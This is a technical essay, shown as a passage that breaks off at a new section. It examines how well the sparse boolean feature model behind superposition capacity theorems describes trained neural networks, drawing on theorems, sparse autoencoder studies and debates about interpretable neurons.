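# How realistic is the sparse boolean feature model behind superposition capacity results?

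## What the sparse boolean feature model assumes, and what is proved from it

Superposition is when a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each layer of a network turns an input, such as a sentence, into a list of d numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in this space, such as the text being in French or mentioning a bridge. If every feature had its own neuron (one of the d coordinates), a layer of 4,096 neurons could represent 4,096 features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the Anthropic researchers Elhage, Hume and colleagues write that neurons matching a single feature seemed rare in the large language models they had studied. They propose that a network gives each feature a direction in activation space instead of a neuron, and fits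 in more directions than there are neurons by letting them overlap slightly.

Since 2024, several groups have proved theorems about how many features a layer can hold and how many it can compute with. Nearly all of these theorems assume a simplified picture of features, the sparse boolean feature model, so their implications for trained networks depend on how well that model describes the features in those networks.

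### The model and its notation

Number the features 1 to m, with m larger than d. Feature i is a function f_i of the input x that equals 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. Write b for the list of all m values on a given input. Each feature has a fixed feature vector φ_i in d-dimensional space, and the network adds φ_i to its activations whenever feature i is present:

a(x) = b_1φ_1 + b_2φ_2 + … + b_mφ_m = Φb.

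The dictionary Φ is a matrix with d rows and m columns, one column per feature vector. On any input, at most k entries of b equal 1, where k is much smaller than d and m. The set of active features is called the support. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) states the model in this form.

The equation assumes that each feature is either fully on or fully off, that each feature has a single direction that is the same on every input, and that the activations are exactly the sum of the active feature vectors. It does not specify how often each feature occurs or which features occur together, but some theorems add assumptions about these.

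To recover feature i, pick a readout r_i, which is another direction in the same space, and compute the inner product r_i · a. The feature vector can serve as its own readout. If all feature vectors have length 1, this gives

φ_i · a = b_i + Σ b_j (φ_i · φ_j), summed over all j other than i.

The sum is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features. At most d directions can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, so some of the overlaps φ_i · φ_j are nonzero once m exceeds d.

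*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three feature vectors in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, so that each pair has overlap −1/2. With only feature 1 active, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and setting negative values to zero recovers the input exactly. With features 1 and 2 active, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which is still enough to identify the active features. With all three active, a case that sparsity rules out, the vectors cancel, every reading is 0, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

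Interference is much smaller when d is large. Two random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03, with a random sign. If ten other features are active, their contributions partly cancel, and the interference is about √(10/1000) = 0.1. A readout with a threshold at 1/2 has a margin of 0.5, which is five times this interference. If all ten overlaps had the same sign, the interference would be about 0.3.

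### What counts as reading a feature

Hänni and colleagues work with a demanding criterion. A set of features is ε-linearly represented if there are readouts r_1, …, r_m such that

|r_i · a(x) − f_i(x)| < ε for every feature i and every input x.

A readout may include a constant term. If no two feature vectors overlap by more than μ, using the feature vectors themselves as readouts meets this criterion with ε slightly above kμ, because at most k features are active and each can contribute up to μ.

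Interpretability researchers often test for a weaker property, linear separability. A feature is linearly separable if some direction r gives a higher value on every input where the feature is present than on every input where it is absent, however small the gap. The size of the gap matters when a later layer uses the feature. Suppose two features are ε-linearly represented, and a neuron takes both readings and computes ReLU(r_i · a + r_j · a − 1), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. If the readings are exactly 0 or 1, the neuron computes the logical AND of the two features, outputting 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If the readings are noisy, its output is off by less than 2ε.

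This can fail if the features are only separable. Hänni and colleagues take inputs from the square of points (u, v) between −1 and 1, with one feature for "u is positive" and another for "v is positive". Both features are separable, but some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, and a layer's output cannot jump from near 0 to near 1 across a gap of zero width. No single layer can therefore compute the AND with a fixed margin. Hänni and colleagues also conclude that no layer can make the AND even linearly separable. That appears to be too strong, because the quantity |u + v| − |u − v| − 2ReLU(−u) − 2ReLU(−v) takes six ReLU neurons and is positive exactly when both u and v are. This construction still lacks a fixed margin, which a circuit with several layers needs.

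Elhage and colleagues used a criterion that is laxer in another respect, because they averaged error over inputs and measured it after a ReLU. The survey's smallest example stores two features in a single dimension, as +1 and −1, with each present independently with probability p. If a is the activation, ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a) recover both features perfectly unless both are present, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01 this decoder accounts for 99 percent of each feature's variance, whereas the best linear readout accounts for half at any p. The same code fails the ε-linear criterion for every ε below 1/2, because the activation is the same when both features are present as when neither is. Whether one dimension can hold two features therefore depends on which readout is allowed and whether errors on rare inputs count.

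### Every pairwise AND from one layer

Networks need to compute with the features they store, so Hänni and colleagues set a task they call universal AND, in which the network must make the AND of each of the m(m−1)/2 pairs of m boolean features readable. Without any computing layer, the readout (b_i + b_j)/2 − 1/4 is within 1/4 of the AND on every input, and no linear readout does better. A computing layer is therefore useful only if it brings the error ε below 1/4.

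The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair, computing ReLU(b_i + b_j − 1), which takes about half a trillion neurons for a million features. The construction instead shares neurons among pairs. In its basic version, the layer receives the m feature values directly, without superposition.

1. Connect each of the d neurons to a random subset of the features. Each connection exists with a small probability p, independently, and has weight 1.
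2. Give every neuron the bias −1 and a ReLU. A neuron with one active feature in its subset outputs 0, with two it outputs 1, with three it outputs 2. It detects that at least two of its features are on, without identifying them.
3. To read the AND of features i and j, find the neurons connected to both and average their outputs. There are about dp² of them.

The average works because its expected value is highest when i and j are both on. Suppose k features are active in total. If i and j are both on, every neuron in the average outputs at least 1, and each other active feature adds 1 to the output of the fraction p of neurons that connect to it, so the expected value is 1 + (k − 2)p. If only i is on, a neuron responds only if it connects to at least one other active feature, and the expected value is (k − 1)p. If neither is on, a neuron must connect to at least two other active features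 to respond, and the expected value drops to about k(k − 1)p²/2.

With m = 1,000,000 features, d = 1,000,000 neurons, p = 0.01 and k = 5, each feature connects to about 10,000 neurons, each pair of features shares about 100, and each triple shares about one. The three expected readings are 1.03, 0.04 and 0.001, where the correct answers are 1, 0 and 0. Using a separate neuron for each pair would require about half a trillion neurons instead of a million.

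Those are averages over the random wiring, but the theorem must also hold for the pairs and triples whose counts fall furthest from the average. Hänni and colleagues therefore set p = log²m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴m shared neurons, enough to keep all the counts near their expected values. The resulting width is of order log⁸m/ε² for any fixed k. This becomes tiny compared with m as m grows, but it is not tiny at sizes one might meet in practice. Shi and colleagues put log⁸m at about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, using base-2 logarithms. With ε = 0.1 and the unknown constant set to 1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron per pair. The theorem establishes only how the width grows with m, so it can't be used to calculate the number of neurons needed.

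Random Gaussian weights also work. The readout gives positive weight to neurons that features i and j push in the same direction and negative weight to the rest, and the error shrinks like 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. This means an untrained layer already makes every AND readable, so a probe that finds the AND of two concepts in a trained model is weak evidence that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues also draw this conclusion.

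### Inputs in superposition, and deep circuits

In a real network, the layer receives d activations, with the m features already in superposition, rather than the m feature values themselves. The fix is to apply readouts first, so that each neuron adds up the readings r_i · a instead of the values b_i. The interference in the readings then enters every neuron.

The paper gives two figures for the width this requires. Its abstract gives about m^(2/3) neurons for the universal AND with superposed inputs. The theorem in the body gives about √m/ε² for that task, on every input with at most k active features, and gives m^(2/3) only for deep circuits. (All these figures leave out powers of log m.) A rough estimate suggests where the larger exponent comes from. A neuron connected to pm features adds up pm readings, each with interference of order √(k/d). If the errors have independent signs, the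 total error in the neuron is about √(pmk/d), and with p near 1/√d this stays below 1 only when d exceeds (mk)^(2/3). At a width of √m, the error in each neuron wired this way would be well above 1, so either the errors must cancel across the neurons that a readout combines or the wiring must change. The paper's corollary for Gaussian weights shows how far cancellation can go. For fixed k, and for m equal to any fixed power of d, there is a layer of width d from which one can read all pairwise ANDs with a worst error of about 1/√d.

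For a single layer whose outputs are only read, width hardly limits the number of features. The limits are tighter when the next layer must compute with the results, because small errors feed into further ANDs and grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correction layer after each computing layer to reduce these errors. Their result for deep networks covers boolean circuits with m gates per level, at most two inputs per gate, and at most k active values at any level. A network of width about m^(2/3)k² and twice the circuit's depth can emulate such a circuit on all but a negligible fraction of the admissible inputs. At fixed k, width d therefore supports about d^(3/2) features, or some 260,000 for d = 4,096, ignoring constants and logarithms. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this result is a proof sketch with supporting material in draft form, so it deserves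 somewhat less weight than the single-layer theorems.

### A limit from counting

None of this rules out a much better construction. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gave the first limit on how well any construction can do. In its setting, a network must compute m′ pairwise ANDs of m inputs, for any choice of pairs and any order of outputs. The architecture must stay the same for every choice, and only the parameters may change.

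The argument is about description length. Fix m′ pairs and consider all the orders in which their ANDs could appear at the output. There are m′! of them, each a different function. If one can set the parameters so as to produce any of these functions, then the parameters identify the order, and a message that picks out one of m′! possibilities takes log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′ log m′. A network of constant depth and width d has of order d² weights. If each weight carries a constant number of bits, d² must be at least of order m′ log m′, so

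d ≥ c√(m′ log m′) for some constant c.

Turned around, d neurons can compute at most of order d²/log d features.

For a million outputs, log₂(m′!) is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, or one square matrix with about 1,520 rows. The bound does not depend on any facts about ReLUs, directions or interference, and it would hold for any device whose parameters determine what it computes. It also still holds if the network makes errors, up to any fixed fraction below one half. Adler and Shavit count errors only on a special set of inputs, one for each of the m′ pairs, with exactly that pair switched on. They need this restriction because all m′ outputs are 0 on most inputs with two active features, so a network that always answered 0 would otherwise pass.

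Far more features can be stored in d dimensions than the counting bound allows a network to compute. Roughly exp(dμ²/4) random unit vectors can be drawn before some pair overlaps by more than μ. With two features active at a time, an overlap of 0.2 still leaves present and absent features distinguishable, because an absent feature reads at most 0.4 and a present one at least 0.8. For d = 4,096, that allows about 6 × 10¹⁷ stored features, compared with 1.4 million under the counting bound for computation with its constant set to 1.

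Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly matches their lower bound. Their network computes any such list of ANDs exactly, with inputs and outputs both in superposition, in a constant number of layers and with order √m′ · log m′ neurons. The abstract gives √(m′ log m′), which would match the lower bound, but the construction in the body is larger by a factor of √(log m′). Each output gets its own random set of neurons, called an "output channel". Each active input of the gate adds 1 to every neuron in that set, and a bias of −1 followed by a ReLU leaves a signal only where both inputs are active. Averaging over the set and applying a threshold then removes the noise from overlapping channels. This works well for inputs that take part in few gates, but those in more than m′^(1/4) gates need separate treatment. Adler and Shavit report that later work with Dan Alistarh found output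 channels in small networks trained in the ordinary way, which is some evidence that training can produce this mechanism.

The construction assumes at most two active inputs, and an extension to k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor that grows exponentially in k.

Hänni and colleagues compute about m²/2 outputs with about √m neurons, roughly the fourth root of the number of outputs, while Adler and Shavit prove that at least the square root is needed. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. "All pairs" is one fixed function, so specifying it takes no bits, while the lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to realise any member of a huge family of functions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) credits the near-quadratic capacity in Adler and Shavit's construction to thresholding after each stage. Shi and colleagues point out that thresholding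 cannot fully explain the gap between the two results, because a linear readout with error below 1/2 also becomes exact after thresholding.

It is therefore debatable how far the lower bound applies to a trained language model. Such a model computes one function, which may have a much shorter description than the worst function in its family. Adler and Shavit reply that the bound concerns what an architecture can express before training fixes its parameters. They sketch how one might extend the bound to language models by comparing models trained on differently shuffled text, but they do not prove the extension.

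### The toy model that came first

The boolean model simplifies the one used in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, where features have magnitudes. Each feature value x_i is 0 with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network compresses the m values into d dimensions as h = Wx and computes a reconstruction x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + c), where c is a bias vector. Training minimises the squared error weighted by each feature's importance I_i, which is the sum of I_i(x_i − x′_i)² over features and inputs.

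A typical run has m = 20 features, d = 5 dimensions and importances 0.7, 0.7², 0.7³ and so on. When every feature is always active, the network represents the five most important features in orthogonal directions and drops the other fifteen. As the features become sparser, it represents more than five by having some of them share dimensions, starting with the less important ones. These features first form pairs that point in opposite directions, then more crowded arrangements.

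In this set-up the network can leave a feature unrepresented, and it can make large errors if they are rare or concern unimportant features. The 2024 boolean model doesn't allow this, because it treats all features equally and a readout that fails for one feature breaks the guarantee. Hänni and colleagues consider their model more general for this reason, since earlier models relied on features of declining importance. The restriction to 0 and 1 is there to make the problem tractable, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) say explicitly in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They keep the decoder of Elhage and colleagues but require it only to identify which features are active. Since a feature with a value of 0.001 would be nearly impossible to tell from an absent one, they force all values to be 0 or 1.

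### Which theorem uses which assumption

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that features can be recovered with up to order √d active when the support is arbitrary, and with up to order d/log m active on average when each feature is on independently with the same probability. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) studies recovery by one fixed linear map, with feature values between −1 and 1. At fixed error, the necessary width grows almost as k², times a logarithm of m. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study pairwise ANDs read from random feature vectors when the support is a uniformly random set of k features. They find sharp widths between 2k log m and 16k log m when k is very small compared with m. The constant depends on how the threshold is set and on whether the expected number of errors must vanish or all outputs must be right with high probability.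 Their width counts only the dimensions of the stored vector, and each AND also has its own readout unit.

In the table, "not needed" means that the result holds whether or not the assumption does.

| Result | Binary values | Sparsity | Independent features | One direction per feature | Equal importance | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, toy model | no, 0 to 1 | each feature off with probability S | yes | yes | no, weights I_i | average over inputs |
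| Hänni and colleagues, one layer | yes | at most k, fixed | not needed | yes | yes | every input |
| Hänni and colleagues, deep circuits | yes | at most k at every level | not needed | yes | yes | all but a negligible fraction |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | yes | at most 2; more at exponential cost | not needed | yes | yes | every input |
| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | yes | exactly 2 | not needed | not needed | yes | more than half of a chosen set |
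| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, any support | yes | up to order √d | not needed | yes | yes | every input |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, random support | yes | up to order d/log m on average | yes | yes | yes | with high probability |
| *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* | no, −1 to 1 | at most k | not needed | yes | yes | every input |
| Li and colleagues | yes | exactly k | nearly: uniform random set | yes | yes | with high probability, or on average |

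Every result in the table assumes sparsity, and the example of three vectors in the plane shows what goes wrong without it. Independence matters only where the guarantee concerns random inputs, because a guarantee for every input automatically covers correlated features. The deep-circuit result falls between these two cases. Its guarantee excludes only a negligible fraction of admissible inputs, but if features are correlated, the inputs a network actually receives are also a tiny, unrepresentative fraction, and the theorem does not ensure that they avoid the exceptions.

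Both theory papers from 2024 list ways their assumptions may not match real networks. Hänni and colleagues assume binary features, but say that features with several levels or a continuous range may well be common. They also say it seems open whether even a significant fraction of features in practice are sparse. They say later evidence could overturn their choice of ε-linear representation, and that their whole way of looking at computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". Adler and Shavit note that their work relies on structured boolean functions and very few active features, which misses the continuous nature of modern models, and that their construction grows exponentially with the number of active features. They also acknowledge that the sharpest form of their lower bound requires the outputs to have a prescribed order. Without one, and with errors allowed, they can prove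 only that the parameters need on the order of m′ bits, so the lower bound on width loses its logarithmic factor and becomes order √m′.

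## What counts as a feature, and how its statistics are measured

Whether few features are on at once, and whether they occur independently, depends on what counts as a feature. Researchers use the word in three ways. A feature can be a property of the input, such as a text mentioning a bridge, whether or not any network registers it. It can be a direction from which a probe (a readout fitted to labelled examples) recovers a property. Or it can be a variable that the network uses, so that later layers respond to its value. The sparse boolean feature model starts with a list of features and a direction for each, so proving theorems about it doesn't require choosing between these meanings. Testing the model on a trained network requires finding the list first, and the values of m and k depend on the method used to find it.

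### Readable properties and used variables

Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer with random weights makes the pairwise ANDs of its inputs readable, so a probe can succeed on a property that the network does not use. Suppose such a layer receives m = 1,000 boolean features, 20 of them active, and is wide enough for all 499,500 ANDs to be readable. If every readable property is a feature, the layer has 500,500 features, of which 210 are active, made up of the original 20 and the 190 ANDs among them. The active share falls from 2 percent to 0.04 percent. The features are also no longer independent, because an AND is on only when both of its inputs are. These statistics change even if later layers use none of the ANDs.

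Linear probes can also miss features, such as two rare ones stored as +1 and −1 in a single dimension, which only a nonlinear decoder reads well. Shi and colleagues therefore tie every claim of readability to a stated class of decoders. They separate it from the claims that the feature vectors have been identified, that behaviour survives when a reconstruction replaces the activations, and that changing one feature changes behaviour along the predicted pathway. The most demanding claim is that an account in terms of features predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. These claims do not necessarily imply one another. For instance, a reconstruction can preserve behaviour without matching how the network computes it.

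Interventions come closer than probes to showing that a network uses a feature, but they can also mislead. One common intervention is steering, where a researcher adds a vector to the activations to change what the model does. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer well for one task but steer for an unrelated task when added together. If these were feature vectors in the boolean model's sense, adding both should give both effects. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the model handles ordinary text, but it does show that a direction can steer as intended without being one of the network's own variables.

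### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe needs someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not, and most published statistics about features in language models come from SAEs. An SAE is a small network with n latents, where n is usually much larger than d. It takes an activation vector a and computes

z = σ(W_enc(a − c) + c′) and â = W_dec z + c,

where c and c′ are bias vectors. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

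‖a − â‖² + S(z).

The squared term penalizes reconstruction error, and σ and S together keep most entries of z at zero. The columns of W_dec estimate the dictionary Φ, and the entries of z estimate the feature values. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied two common versions in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty S. A JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes every latent below a learned threshold and adds a penalty λ to the loss for each latent that remains active. The average number of active latents is called L0.

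In a TopK autoencoder, the researcher chooses L0 before training, and in a JumpReLU autoencoder, the choice of λ largely determines it. L0 is therefore not a measurement of k, the number of features active at once. For example, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained TopK autoencoders with L0 set to 32 for the smallest and 128 for the largest, even though k was the same for all of them because they were trained on the same activations.

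The reconstruction error at a given L0 is more informative, but only when compared with a baseline, because a large dictionary can partly reproduce anything. For example, an untrained dictionary of 131,072 random directions can partly reproduce a point drawn from a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, which has no features in any sense. The 128 directions (0.1 percent) that best align with the point, with fitted coefficients, reproduce about 27 percent of its squared length, compared with 3 percent for 128 directions chosen at random. Real activations are even easier to reconstruct because they vary more in some directions than in others, whether or not the underlying features are sparse. Evidence for sparse features therefore has to come from how much better an autoencoder reconstructs real activations than noise with the same covariance.

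Interpretability results for latents also need a baseline. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who prevented autoencoders' directions from moving far from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The usual tests measure how well a verbal description predicts when a latent is active, or how an edit along its direction changes the output. An autoencoder can evidently score well on such tests without the right dictionary.

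Sparsity also comes from the text itself. Most words are absent from most sentences, so even a network with random weights produces activations that carry sparse properties of its input. A natural control is therefore to train the same autoencoder on a randomly initialised copy of the model. Interpretable latents in the copy must come from the text and the architecture, so only the difference between the two models can be evidence of what training added.

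### What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

If activations were an exact sparse sum and an autoencoder had learned every feature vector, its error would be close to zero. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that error falls as a power of n towards a constant above zero. Engels and colleagues studied the remaining error, which they called dark matter. They ran about 247,000 activations from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B through public autoencoders, then tried to predict the error from the original activation vector using linear regression.

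The error was surprisingly predictable. In most layers, a linear function of the activations explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length. A linear map explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error vector itself, with lower percentages for larger autoencoders. The same tokens also tended to have large errors at every autoencoder size.

Missing boolean features would produce this pattern. If the autoencoder has learned only some of the feature vectors, its error is the sum of b_iφ_i over the missing features. If those vectors have length 1 and overlap little, the squared length of the error is roughly the sum of b_i², which equals the sum of b_i because each b_i is 0 or 1. This sum is linear in the feature values, so adding up the readouts for the missing features gives a single direction that predicts it. Dense Gaussian noise would behave differently,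 because a noise vector and its negative are equally likely, so its squared length has no linear relation to the vector.

The part of the error that the linear map cannot predict looks less like missing features. Its length is harder to predict from the activations, and in the middle layers, at a fixed L0, it stays at about the same fraction of the total variance even as n grows by orders of magnitude. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the error separately, the one for the unpredictable part reconstructed worse and gave less interpretable latents. This part still raises the model's loss in proportion to its size when the reconstruction replaces the activations. Choosing the latents by optimisation instead of with the trained encoder reduced it only slightly, so a weak encoder is not the main cause. Features that need several dimensions are another possible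 cause.

Some of what autoencoders miss is important for prediction. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much it hurts a model to insert a then state-of-the-art autoencoder at one layer of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. With the autoencoder inserted, the model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, agreed with the general point but replied that it is hard to convert loss into computing power reliably. Bushnaq also pointed out that a dictionary could capture only 10 or 50 percent of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. A dictionary can therefore have a good loss score while lacking most of the features, including most of the rare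 ones.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Autoencoders of different sizes, or even with different random seeds, often learn different latents. If many dictionaries describe the activations equally well, it makes little sense to ask how many features a network has or how often they occur together. Peng and colleagues proved that, under certain premises, only one efficient dictionary exists. They also checked their theoretical results in the proof assistant Lean. The premises are these:

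- Activations are exactly Φz, where Φ has m columns of length 1 and z lists the feature values, all of them zero or positive, with at most k nonzero on any input.
- Different sparse combinations stay apart. For some fixed γ > 0, ‖Φv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. The difference between two admissible lists of feature values has at most 2k nonzero entries, so no two of them can produce the same activations.
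- The inputs are rich. For every set of k features, the values that these features take together do not fit into any finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces.

Peng and colleagues consider a second dictionary with n directions that also reproduces every activation exactly, maps different sparse combinations of its directions to different activations, and uses at most k′ directions per input. They show that k′ cannot be smaller than k, however large n is. If n < m, then k′ must be at least 2k. If n = m and k′ = k, the second dictionary is the original with its columns reordered. The theorem does not exclude a second dictionary with n = m that uses slightly more than k directions per input, because the 2k bound applies only when n < m.

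Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every morning might coin a single word for the pair. Describing a tree on its own would then take two words, the new one and another meaning "without the pavement", so the new word saves nothing if trees and pavements also occur apart. The proof links each original feature vector to the rival directions needed to write it. If the rival always uses fewer than 2k directions, every group of original vectors links to at least as many rival directions. Hall's marriage theorem then implies that each original vector can be paired with a different rival direction, so n is at least m.

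The richness premise fails for the sparse boolean model. Boolean features take one combination of values for each support, so any k of them produce at most 2^k points, which always fit on finitely many lines. For k = 2, a rival set of directions can break the theorem's conclusion. It keeps all m feature vectors and adds one direction parallel to φ_i + φ_j for each pair, so every input needs one direction instead of two. The rival is much larger, at m + m(m−1)/2 directions, but if the premise held, the theorem would rule it out at any size. Uniqueness therefore depends on feature magnitudes varying separately. If features are strictly boolean, it is impossible to tell from the activations alone whether "a tree and a pavement" is two features or one.

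Real autoencoders are too small and too approximate for the first theorem to apply, so Peng and colleagues proved a second one for dictionaries of limited size. Let p_i be the probability that feature i is active, and let T(n) be the sum of these probabilities over all but the n most common features. An autoencoder of size n with the right L0, and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, recovers every feature for which p_i is at least a constant times T(n). The theorem again assumes that magnitudes vary, and also that for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. If p_i falls as 1/i^α with α > 1, the guarantee covers only about the n^(1−1/α) most common features. For n = 131,072 and the constant set to 1, that is about 360 features when α = 2 and 7 when α = 1.2. Simulated autoencoders recovered far more features.

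The theorem does lead to testable predictions. Common features should reappear in every larger autoencoder and in autoencoders trained on different data. Peng and colleagues checked this on Google's gemini-embedding-2, with d = 3,072, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with d = 4,096, two embedding models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 73 percent of Gemini directions and 69 percent of Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger sizes. Between autoencoders trained on different sets of texts, 26 to 59 percent of directions matched. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the figure was at most 15 percent, with a median of 1 percent. The largest autoencoders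 were also best at recovering general and specific properties together, such as a word's first letter and its first two letters.

These results are good evidence that SAE latents are more than accidents of training. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in 3,072 dimensions, where random directions overlap by about 0.02, and the principal components show that similar data alone do not produce the matches. But stability does not show that a model uses the latents. Around 11,000 latents, or 8 percent, had a closely correlated partner in the other model's largest autoencoder, but even a latent shared by two separately trained models could reflect a regularity in the texts. The experiment also does not measure k, which Peng and colleagues chose. They note that the predictions still need testing on other representations, such as a language model's residual stream.

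### The case for reading neurons directly

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the search for hidden dictionaries had rested on a mistake and that individual neurons in a transformer's MLP layers are mostly understandable after all. Each neuron computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). In recent models the number can be positive or negative.

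*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. For comparison, in 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Many apparent mixtures were gradual extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

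The essay's strongest evidence against superposition comes from image models. Some of the best-known examples of neurons that respond to unrelated features came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In a version with a modified architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining more unrelated features as superposition predicts.

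Cammarata warns that the 90 percent figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. The figure is also affected by counting positive and negative poles separately. A neuron that cleanly represents one feature when positive and an unrelated feature when negative counts as two clean poles, even though it stores two features in one dimension, as +1 and −1. Elhage and colleagues found this opposite-pair arrangement in their toy models. The audit is evidence against neurons that mix many unrelated features, but it doesn't rule out two features per neuron.

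Measuring neurons avoids the circularity of autoencoders, because neurons aren't trained with a term that rewards sparsity. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the essay, measured sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had one function or a single dominant one, but some were truly polysemantic.

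Other models give a different result. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token when loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so it needed about 4,600 neurons per layer on average, and its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. If each neuron counts as a feature with its own feature vector, k is close to d, whereas the sparse boolean feature model assumes that k is far smaller. With random directions and contributions of equal size, interference would be around √(4,600/5,376), or 0.93, nearly twice the margin of 0.5. But contributions in a real model are very unequal, and later layers may never need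 to read most neurons individually, so this estimate is more a problem for treating neurons as boolean features than for the network.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, because it fires in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the Gospel of John. It adds the name "John" in both prompts, so it has only one job if judged by its output.

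That distinction matters for superposition because a neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron shared between two unrelated features would push the stream towards both whenever it fired for either. Finding that few output vectors do this counts against such sharing. However, Shone and Dunlap interpret output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the effect of an activation by averaging gradients over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients from some positions corrupt this average. A lens that brings out the main concepts in a vector may also miss the many small overlaps on which the theoretical constructions depend.

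Clean neurons would not remove superposition from the residual stream, and may even require it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so 458,752 output vectors share a stream of 4,096 dimensions. If a large part of those neurons write distinct concepts, the concepts have to overlap. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models near full capacity to have both clean neurons and superposition in the stream. Linsefors argues that compression is needed much more in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference for error correction to be worthwhile. A method that splits trained weights into components also found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons.

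On this view, theorems about storing features in overlapping directions could still describe the residual stream, but theorems about computing more features than there are neurons would not describe what trained MLP layers do. If each pole of a neuron computes at most one feature, a layer of 14,336 neurons computes at most 28,672. The deep-circuit construction of Hänni and colleagues would allow about 1.7 million at that width, ignoring constants and logarithms. Adler and Shavit's counting bound, taken as d²/log₂ d with its constant set to 1, is about 15 million. The figure of 28,672 assumes that each feature belongs to a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. A layer could therefore hold more facts than neurons by combining clean neurons in different ways, and whether those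 combinations count as features again depends on whether later layers use them.

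## Guarantees for every input and guarantees for typical inputs

The number of features that fit into a layer depends partly on which inputs the layer must get right. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input with at most k active features. With m = 1,000,000 features and k = 10, there are about 2.8 × 10^53 possible supports (sets of active features) of size ten, and the guarantee fails if any readout is wrong on even one of them. A random-input guarantee allows exceptions. If the active features are drawn at random, all readouts are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

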